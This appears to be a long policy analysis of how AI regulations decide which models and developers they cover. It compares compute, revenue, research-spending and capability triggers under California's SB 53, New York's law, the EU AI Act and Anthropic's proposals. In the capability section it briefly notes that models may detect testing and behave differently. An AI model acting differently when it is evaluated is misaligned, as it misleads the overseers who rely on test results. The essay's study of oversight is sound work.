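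Splitting a training run across data centres is difficult because the chips have to exchange updates throughout training, and distance slows the exchange. But large companies have good reasons to solve this problem, since five two-gigawatt sites are easier to supply with power than one ten-gigawatt site. Start-ups and universities would like to pool their chips too. Hyperdimensional didn't expect the leading American companies to split runs to hide them, and gave no example of anyone doing so. To detect runs hidden this way, regulators would need to add up each customer's computing use across data centres, including those owned by different cloud companies.

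### The efficiency arithmetic

Even if officials could see and count all the compute, a fixed compute threshold would weaken as developers learned to do more with each FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper places 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks. It uses families of Llama models that shared a training method to estimate how much extra compute raises capability, then attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods.

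If a capability needs C FLOP now and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will need C / g^t FLOP after t years. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |

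*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate, which is an older estimate. Ho and colleagues found the ninefold rate when they followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models. They stress how uncertain these estimates are. The yearly improvement could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which Llama family they used.

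They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If so, the compute needed will fall more slowly than in the table as the runs get smaller. But the sixfold estimate excludes distilled models, which can reach a given capability with even less counted compute.

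Cheaper chips add to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP at $70 million. With the sixfold rate and cheaper chips combined, the same capability would cost about $9 million after one year and little more than $1 million after two. Many more organisations could then afford it, and a regulator that wanted to keep covering it would have more models to check.

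Progress may have sped up since those estimates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Loss also depends on how much compute OpenAI used, so efficiency may not have improved seven times faster. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability haven't accelerated to the same extent.

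### Do the leaders still stand out?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that most of these techniques still start from a large base model. Epoch AI agrees that reasoning training works well only on a strong pretrained model, and a distilled model needs a capable teacher. The 2026 evidence partly supports this, since the newer models AISI tested made better use of extra inference, but a newer model isn't always a bigger one.

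But a strong base no longer needs more than 10^26 FLOP, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. The reply therefore supports a line at 10^25 better than one at 10^26. A company can also add reasoning to another firm's model, and it avoids the EU's duties for new models if it uses less than a third of the original compute.

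A second reply is that the leading companies will put their savings into larger runs and so stay above the line. They are certainly buying more compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing costs reached almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. But a company can spend much of this money on experiments or on serving customers rather than on individual training runs. A commenter replying to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's largest models exceed 10^26 and that its next big run will use about 1.5 × 10^27. If that is right, a high line would still catch the top model at each company but miss others close behind it.

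The most persuasive reply is that a filter only has to identify the leading developers, because dangerous abilities will probably appear first in their models. Epoch AI also expects new capabilities to keep coming from the developers that spend the most compute. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with publicly available weights was only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 3.8 × 10^25 after six and a half months. A developer could then reproduce it below the American threshold but still above the European one.

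The other developers also have plenty of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the AI Act works in practice because officials can keep track of a few obvious leaders, and that a larger field would strain the AI Office's resources. A filter that finds the leaders therefore gives the regulator perhaps half a year's warning before others catch up. That is useful if officials can act in time, for example by arranging for software companies to fix the weaknesses a model has found.

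### Adding inference to the count

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting unusually high inference compute into its equivalent in training compute. At their conversion rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 1,000 times the normal inference compute would count as one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

The result depends heavily on the exchange rate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* derives its exponent of 0.7 from a range of 0.5 to 1. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 50 times the normal inference, an exponent of 0.5 gives 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU line, while an exponent of 1 gives 5 × 10^25, five times the line. The right exponent also depends on the task, so the same model could be over the line for cybersecurity and under it for medicine.

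A more basic problem is that the person using the model often decides how much inference to use. One customer could push a model over the threshold while everyone else stayed below it. For this reason, the essay objects that such a threshold would regulate uses of a model instead of the model itself. If the weights are public, the developer may never learn how much compute users spend.

Regulators would also have many more models to watch. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that heavy inference in mathematics and coding could make models trained with 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP relevant, and that hundreds of models exceed 10^23. If checking the form for each model took 40 hours, checking 300 of them would take eight people a year. Regulators also couldn't tell from a form about training how anyone later ran the model.

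*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates what proper records would involve. It proposes that AI companies log all their computing work, including which model served each customer and how many tokens it processed, and publish a breakdown that outside auditors verify. The proposal is meant to check whether companies have slowed down AI research, not to decide which models a law covers. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. Some of the work would be harder to classify because some customers have paid for their conversations not to be stored.

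Ansari found that 15 of 20 possible methods for monitoring or controlling inference use technology already in commercial use. But their readiness depends on the company cooperating and on users lacking great technical skill, and a regulator trying to catch evasion can't assume either.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a simpler version, which would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that developers had trained to benefit from long reasoning. Officials could often tell from the product whether a model reasons at length. But as reasoning becomes standard, this comes close to lowering the threshold to 10^24 for every model, which would bring many more notifications.

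Leaving inference out of the trigger and putting it into the obligation would be more practical. The rule could then require the developer of a covered model to test it at several inference budgets and report whether its performance was still rising at the highest one. AISI already tests models at different budgets, because a low limit can lead testers to underestimate what a model can do. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Such tests cost more than ordinary ones, but the developer can pay for them and officials can repeat a few. The regulator would still need another way to cover dangerous models below the compute threshold, such as the EU's power of designation.

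## Compute plus company size: California, New York, Illinois and the 2026 federal drafts

Three American states have paired the compute count with the size of the company behind the model, which is much easier to check. California came first with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

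### Who the state laws cover

SB 53 sorts developers into two tiers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

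Most of the duties apply only to the large developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A smaller frontier developer mainly has to publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents.

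The revenue threshold also determines whom the state can fine. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A smaller developer that never publishes its reports faces no fine under SB 53. However, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size and ask the court for legal fees, so the whistleblower rules can be enforced without any state staff.

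Legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, close to California's law. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies it covers. The department already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, so it has experience funding staff through fees. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by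 SB 53. Each state has less work to do when their definitions match more closely, since a company's revenue is the same whichever state looks it up.

### Three offices and no register

Three bodies carry out SB 53 in California, according to the California Legislature (2025). The Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports. The Attorney General enforces the law, and the Department of Technology advises the legislature on the definitions. SB 53 doesn't set a budget or staffing level for any of them, but the emergency office has begun to hire specialists. Michael Chen, a contributor to *Trust but Verify*, moved there from Oxford. Attorney General Rob Bonta says his office is monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

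None of these offices decides in advance whom the law covers. A developer doesn't have to register or to declare its training compute. The report it publishes with a new model must give the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a few other details, but needn't include the number of operations used in training. California therefore relies on developers to classify themselves, which carries the risk of null compliance that Bommasani and colleagues warned about.

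Even specialists have trouble saying which companies SB 53 covers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that it applies to five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model meets the compute threshold. If so, the law would apply only to companies that had started training a larger model. The claim about current models is probably wrong, since Epoch AI had already counted two above 10^26 in April 2025, but SB 53 provides no official public figure that would settle the question.

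### Why revenue is cheap to check

A regulator can usually find a company's revenue in an hour or two. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and private ones prepare accounts for investors, lenders and tax authorities. The French firms that declared 49 employees could do so because hardly anyone else used that figure. A developer that understated its revenue to investors as well as the state to escape SB 53 would look weaker to the people who pay for its chips. If it gave the state a different figure from the one it gave investors, the two documents would be good evidence against it.

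Because a large frontier developer has to meet both the compute and revenue tests, an agency can apply the quicker one first. Suppose 30 developers might be covered, a revenue check takes two hours and a compute check takes 40 hours. Checking everyone's compute would take 1,200 hours. If the agency starts with revenue and only ten developers are above $500 million, it needs 60 hours for the revenue checks and 400 for the compute checks. This order saves no time for the lower tier, where only compute matters, but the state can't fine those companies.

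Affiliates make the revenue test harder to apply. SB 53 adds the revenue of any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. A small lab inside a large group is therefore a large developer from its first day, and the group can't avoid this by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. But the law doesn't define control. Full ownership clearly qualifies, but it is harder to say whether a cloud company controls a lab when it holds 30% of the shares, has a seat on the board and supplies all the lab's chips. The cloud company's revenue alone could put the lab over the threshold. To decide, the state would need a lawyer with access to the contracts.

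A start-up can also have plenty of money but no revenue. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, which a new company could raise before it has sold anything. It would then be a frontier developer, but it would not need a safety framework and would face no fines. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first earns $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", but a company below the revenue threshold may be at the frontier.

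SB 53 can be harder to apply to foreign developers. Its definitions don't mention where a company is based, so a Chinese developer can be a large frontier developer. The developer's revenue is public if it is listed, but if a private investment fund owns it, the state may find no accounts and may have to trace its affiliates through owners in several countries. California would also need a court with jurisdiction over the company and assets from which to collect a fine. A developer that gives away its model's weights may have no customers or office in the state.

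### A frontier model below the line

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in California's SB 53. Many used "considerably less", according to the passage that backslashN quotes. The disclosure tests SB 53's definitions because some of those models were at the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published it on 4 December 2026. He wasn't writing about state law, but responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree to common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Anthropic's figure and SB 53's count both include reinforcement learning, so the two numbers are roughly comparable.

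The word "most" suggests that at least one of the models exceeded 10^26. A commenter replying to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded it, and probably Opus 5.5, but that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 did not. If any of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its billions of dollars in revenue make it a large one.

A developer can't lose that status by training smaller models later, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no expiry date. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting system would have let a company stop reporting after seven quarterly reports with nothing new. But most of the duties in SB 53 concern the developer's frontier models, which don't include any models it trains below the compute threshold.

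| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Don't retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Every frontier developer | Any foundation model |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports | Large frontier developers | Any foundation model |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
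| Publish a report at release | Every frontier developer, with risk assessments from large ones | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Frontier models; reports on others are optional |

The whistleblower duties apply to the whole company once one of its models crosses the compute threshold, and they protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models. The duty to have a framework also applies to the company, but the framework only has to cover its frontier models. Whether a release report or an incident report is required depends on the individual model.

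Suppose a large developer trains model A with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a year later trains model B from scratch with 8 × 10^25, using better methods. B is more capable and more dangerous. The company must publish a report when it releases A, but not when it releases B. It can also leave B out of its framework and the summaries it sends to the emergency office. An engineer who fears that B could help someone make a biological weapon can safely tell the Attorney General, and that may be the only way the state learns of the danger.

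The developer could still turn B into a frontier model by accident, because SB 53 adds later training to the original total. Another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring B to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. A company that keeps improving one base model will eventually cross it, unless it resets the count by training a new model from scratch. This could encourage some wasteful training, though starting again would usually cost more than publishing a report.

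Distillation may leave more capability outside the compute threshold. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later modifications, but it does not mention the larger model that a smaller one imitates or the compute used to generate training data. A company could therefore distil a model trained with 10^27 operations into one trained with 5 × 10^25 and release only the smaller one, without a report. The larger model would still be subject to the duties on internal use.

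A similar gap arises when one company builds on another's model. Read literally, the definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. This protects the many small firms that fine-tune someone else's large model, without a separate fraction like the EU's one-third. But if one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model of 1.4 × 10^26 that may have no frontier developer.

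California's legislators foresaw part of the problem when they wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. They didn't mention a leading company whose best models fall below the law's compute threshold. Such a company may publish the same reports voluntarily, but it can stop at any time, and the state can't fine it for omissions.

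The disclosure also shows how hard it is for outsiders to estimate the count. The commenter who replied to backslashN had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 and now suspects they used much less. Before December, a state official who relied on that estimate would have assumed that SB 53 required release reports for those models.

### Regulating the company by its research spending

One way to avoid mismatches between a company's status and its models' status is to drop the model test. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the company as a whole and use its spending on AI research and development as the trigger. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank instead of approving each loan.

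The proposal suits the way AI companies now work. A research budget includes reinforcement learning, synthetic data, failed experiments and the training of helper models, so nobody has to decide which of these count toward a particular model's compute. A company also would not fall outside the rule just because its newest model was cheap to train. Some of the risks aren't tied to one released model. Thieves could steal weights from a badly secured company before it releases anything, and a company's own staff may use an unreleased model to do research.

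It would also have covered model B in the example above. If the duties apply to every important model that a covered company makes, it doesn't matter that B used only 8 × 10^25 operations.

Spending is harder to check than revenue. Large technology companies report a single figure for research and development, which includes phones and advertising software. To find the AI share, someone has to divide up salaries and the cost of shared data centres. A company near the threshold could assign more of its chips to serving customers and fewer to research to stay under it. Tax law provides a partial check, because American companies can claim a credit for research, which gives them a reason to report plenty of it. But the credit doesn't separate AI from other research, and tax returns are confidential.

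A spending trigger can also cover the wrong companies. A driverless-car company may spend billions on AI without making a general-purpose model, so the law would need an exemption or a second test to exclude such firms.

The opposite error, missing a company that should be covered, is more serious. If the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, a company with a small budget can soon reproduce what a rich one did, and its spending may never come near the threshold. A spending threshold identifies the companies most likely to reach a dangerous capability first but, like a compute threshold that rises with the frontier, does little about those that reach it later.

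A fixed dollar threshold also becomes outdated quickly. A threshold of $1 billion in research spending might well have missed Anthropic in 2023, when its computing costs were less than half that. According to You's figures, by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending $1 billion on computing about every nine days. Some of that pays for serving customers, but the company would still exceed the threshold by a wide margin. For now, that margin makes the leading companies easy to identify without exact accounts. If smaller developers' budgets grow as fast, the regulator will have to examine many more of them unless the threshold rises too.

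### Anthropic's combination

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026), addressed mainly to the US federal government, proposes a trigger that combines all three facts. The trigger covers developers that make models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The two alternatives close a gap in SB 53, since a well-funded company without customers can meet the spending test. A compute threshold of 10^25 also covers leading developers whose models fall below California's threshold. Anthropic presumably knew in June how little compute its models used, although it didn't publish this until December. The rule would cover Anthropic, which has an interest in the details because rules it can easily afford may be expensive for a smaller rival.

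The table applies three triggers to five hypothetical companies: SB 53, Anthropic's proposal, and a pure spending test of $1 billion. It counts all their revenue as AI revenue.

| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue | AI research | SB 53 | Spending test | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $8 billion | Outside | Covered | Covered |
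| Rich start-up with no product | 3 × 10^25 | None | $1.2 billion | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Lean start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $400 million | Lighter duties | Outside | Outside |
| Driverless-car company | 10^24 | $600 million | $2 billion | Outside | Covered | Outside |
| Start-up that adapts open models | 10^22 | $5 million | $10 million | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Anthropic's proposal gives the most sensible result for four of the five. The exception is the lean start-up, which would have no duties even though it has trained the largest model in the table. SB 53 at least requires it to publish a report and disclose incidents, though the state couldn't fine it for failing to.

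The proposal is harder to administer than SB 53 in one respect, because it counts only revenue derived from AI, while SB 53 counts all revenue. The two are the same for a company that sells only a chatbot, but a search company that puts AI answers above its adverts would have to estimate how much it earned from the answers. In practice, officials could often skip this estimate, because a company of that size will usually exceed $1 billion in AI research spending. The difficult cases would be medium-sized software firms that have added AI to an existing product and have also trained a model using more than 10^25 operations.

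Anthropic also treats individual models differently. Every six months, a covered developer would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to the public, plus any much riskier ones it uses internally. It would publish a separate document for any new model that was materially more capable, in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, than any covered model it had released before, or that had weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. This test would help with models like B because the developer can apply it using its own test results, and the state doesn't need an agreed score at which models in general become dangerous.

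The framework, however, doesn't specify what makes a model "covered". It describes covered models as those capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but its numerical tests apply to the developer. A company could argue that a small model falls outside the rule even though the company itself is covered. Legislators who adopted the framework would do better to state that the duties extend to every general-purpose model from a covered developer, except those clearly weaker than the developer's earlier releases.

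Anthropic notes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall over time, and that a capability threshold may then make sense. Under its framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also invites other governments to adapt the recommendations to their own capacity. This matters because a state with few specialists could apply the company test long before it could judge the risk reports.

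### Would a federal rule reach start-ups?

Reports of a draft federal bill brought the argument to Washington in October 2026. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would cover start-ups. Whether he is right depends on how the bill combines its tests and what he means by a start-up.

The objection would be strong against a rule that used 10^25 FLOP alone. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of that size costs about $7 million, which a young company could afford after one successful funding round. Many such companies would have to track their compute, pay lawyers and perhaps publish safety plans before they had a product.

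If a compute rule also required $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, the objection that it burdens start-ups would be weak. It would reach only start-ups with more money than most established companies have. Such a firm may be two years old and sell nothing, but it can afford a safety team. A rule that required a company to meet only one of the tests, compute or size, would have the flaws of both, since it could cover a small company for its compute alone and a carmaker for its research budget.

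Legislators could also limit costs for small firms that cross a compute threshold by giving them lighter duties, as California did. Publishing a page of facts about a model costs a company much less than hiring an outside evaluator.

Federal legislation could change the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and its yearly review must follow a federal definition to the extent that the definition fits SB 53's purposes. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a regime at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. A Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A federal rule with a narrow trigger could therefore reduce overall coverage if it displaced state rules for companies it didn't cover.

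### California's yearly review

By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The aim is for the first two to keep applying to models and developers at the frontier, and for the third to apply to "well-resourced" frontier developers. Kaplan's post, published four weeks before the first deadline, is strong evidence that the definition of a frontier model no longer meets that aim.

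The department has to consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple the decision is, and whether anyone else can verify it. These considerations closely match the criteria that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to the governor. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would do well on the first two, but an outsider still couldn't verify the count. The department could easily improve on that by recommending that developers state each model's training compute in their release reports.

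Extending the release reports to all capable models from a company that already qualifies would make verification easier, because the public can see which company released a model and the state would have to establish the company's status only once.

The department can only recommend changes to the definition. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A new definition therefore requires a new law, and Moses explains that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A change recommended in January 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a threshold that suits today's models will be out of date by the time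 it takes effect.

California is already considering much broader coverage. In November 2026 its Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the standards did cover every AI company, the state would barely need a size or compute trigger, but it would need many inspectors. Outside auditors could do some of the work, but they won't be ready soon. Moses reports that the criteria for the state's voluntary verification bodies are due in May 2027 and that its compulsory register of AI auditors starts in 2029.

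By contrast, a bill that Attorney General Bonta and state senator Josh Becker announced on 7 December would apply to the five AI labs "moving fastest", according to Focal News, and would limit the share of computing power they may devote to AI that builds more capable successors. The labs would have to publish monthly reports, which independent evaluators would verify, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter.

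A fixed number of companies makes the workload easy to plan, since five companies send 60 reports a year. But Becker didn't specify the five, so someone has to rank companies to choose them. If the ranking depends on research compute, officials will also need figures from the sixth and seventh companies, and each will have a reason to report slightly less than the fifth.

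## Capability as the trigger: company safety frameworks and the US federal review of 2026

Compute and revenue matter to legislators only as signs that a model might be dangerous, while a capability trigger is based on tests for the danger itself. With such a trigger, a law meant to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons can cover the models that give such help, whatever they cost to train and whoever owns them. It would cover an efficient model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations once testers found it dangerous, but not a huge model that was harmless.

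Governor Newsom seemed to want something like a capability trigger when he vetoed SB 1047. The EU's AI Act also formally classifies models by capability, although the Commission uses compute to avoid testing most of them and can designate others case by case. In Diver's terms, a capability trigger should have better congruence than any proxy, but it is much less accessible because somebody has to run the test and the people affected have to accept the result.

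### What a test has to settle

If a law covered any model that helps people make biological weapons, officials would need to know which people it meant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new kinds. An experiment on students would therefore reveal little about whether a model reaches the higher threshold.

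Someone must then choose the test. A written virology exam is easy to run, but a model can pass it without being much use in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a more realistic method. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates.

Such trials need many participants. Suppose 10% of novices succeed unaided and 20% succeed with the model. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 50 in each, they would miss it about seven times in ten, and the developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant effect.

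The result also depends on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. At Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, larger token budgets led to better results. Anthropic's early policy fixed this effort at 1% of compute. In October 2024 the company instead required testers to match the effort it expects from real attackers. The new standard is closer to the purpose of the test, but outsiders will find it harder to check because nobody knows how much effort attackers will make.

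Even a perfect experiment produces a number, so the law has to set a cut-off. Without one, it is unclear whether a rise from 10% to 20% counts as "significant" help. The cut-off also needs a safety margin, because the developer will keep improving the model after the test. Anthropic first used a sixfold margin, then dropped it because it thought the science wasn't mature enough to determine the right size.

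The developer is the obvious party to run the test because it has the model, the computers and the staff, but it has the most to lose from a high score. A government laboratory has no product to protect, but it needs access to the model and has to hire people who could earn far more at the companies. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even an honest tester can get a misleading result.

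A capability trigger also can't govern the start of training, when there is no model to test. If testing happens only at release, no one tests the model while the company is using it internally. A test result goes out of date as the developer adds tools and trains the model further. Anthropic originally repeated its full assessment after every three months of such improvements, but lengthened the interval to six months because running the tests left its teams little time to improve them. A regulator would have the same workload problem with every developer at once.

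### Anthropic's retreat from a binary trigger

Companies have had more practice with capability triggers than governments have. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

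Anthropic loosened the tests first, in October 2024, when it stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for advance board approval to make sense. It also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, so that reaching it would prompt more testing instead of stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't require those safeguards.

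In February 2026 Anthropic also loosened the consequences of reaching a threshold. Semafor describes the earlier policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, dropped that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

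Part of Anthropic's reasoning is that if one careful company pauses, less careful ones may take the lead. This is a good reason for a company to avoid a binding trigger, but it is also a reason to put one in law, since a law can bind all the rivals at once.

The rest of the reasoning is about measurement, which a law wouldn't make easier. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. A regulator would face the same ambiguity and start with less knowledge of the models.

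Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether either promise applies.

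In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic moved from something like a rule to a standard. Its old policy listed required controls, while the new one recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic suggests that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make this argument and whether it is good enough. The third parties would need considerable expertise, because judging an argument about a new model is harder than comparing a score with a cut-off.

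California's SB 53 gives company frameworks some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to follow what they publish. Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document. But companies can still change the triggers they write. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel biological weapons in May. The revisions may well have been improvements, but an agency enforcing these thresholds would have had to learn three new definitions in four months.

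### A biology decision

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the biology threshold that the company rewrote in May. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The definition leaves a lot to decide. A model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that now prevents people from developing new chemical or biological weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and the help of recent PhD graduates from top programmes. With the model, this team must be able to do everything from designing the agent to releasing it, work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

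Nobody can directly test how much a model helps a team make a weapon, because a faithful experiment would involve making the weapon. Testers have to divide the work into harmless pieces, measure how much the model helps with each, and decide whether success on the pieces would mean success on the whole task. They also have to estimate how well the same team would have done with the AI of 2023. The few hundred specialists best qualified to make these judgements are hard to hire.

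Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same mixed results. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that tests of this kind would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decisions on its risk assessments. Outside review is compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, so a biology decision doesn't by itself require it. The trust that helps govern the company can ask for a review at any time.

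Anthropic handled the lower threshold more simply. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it treated that earlier model as having reached the threshold, which calls for safeguards such as filters on dangerous questions. A regulator could similarly presume that every leading model has reached a threshold unless its developer shows otherwise. Officials would avoid most of the measuring, and developers who disagreed would pay for the evidence. Some models would have filters they didn't need, but that seems acceptable.

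### Checking one threshold from outside

Someone outside the company has checked Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model would meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider it met if its AI capabilities were improving at twice the pace they reached without much help from AI, and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. This is a demanding standard. If capabilities used to grow ninefold in a year, with compute and better methods each contributing a factor of three, they would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

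METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

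At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, more than a third of the 3,000 assumed earlier for a full evaluation. Yet METR examined only one threshold at one company, and it relied on records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Repeating this at 20 developers would take 15 people one year.

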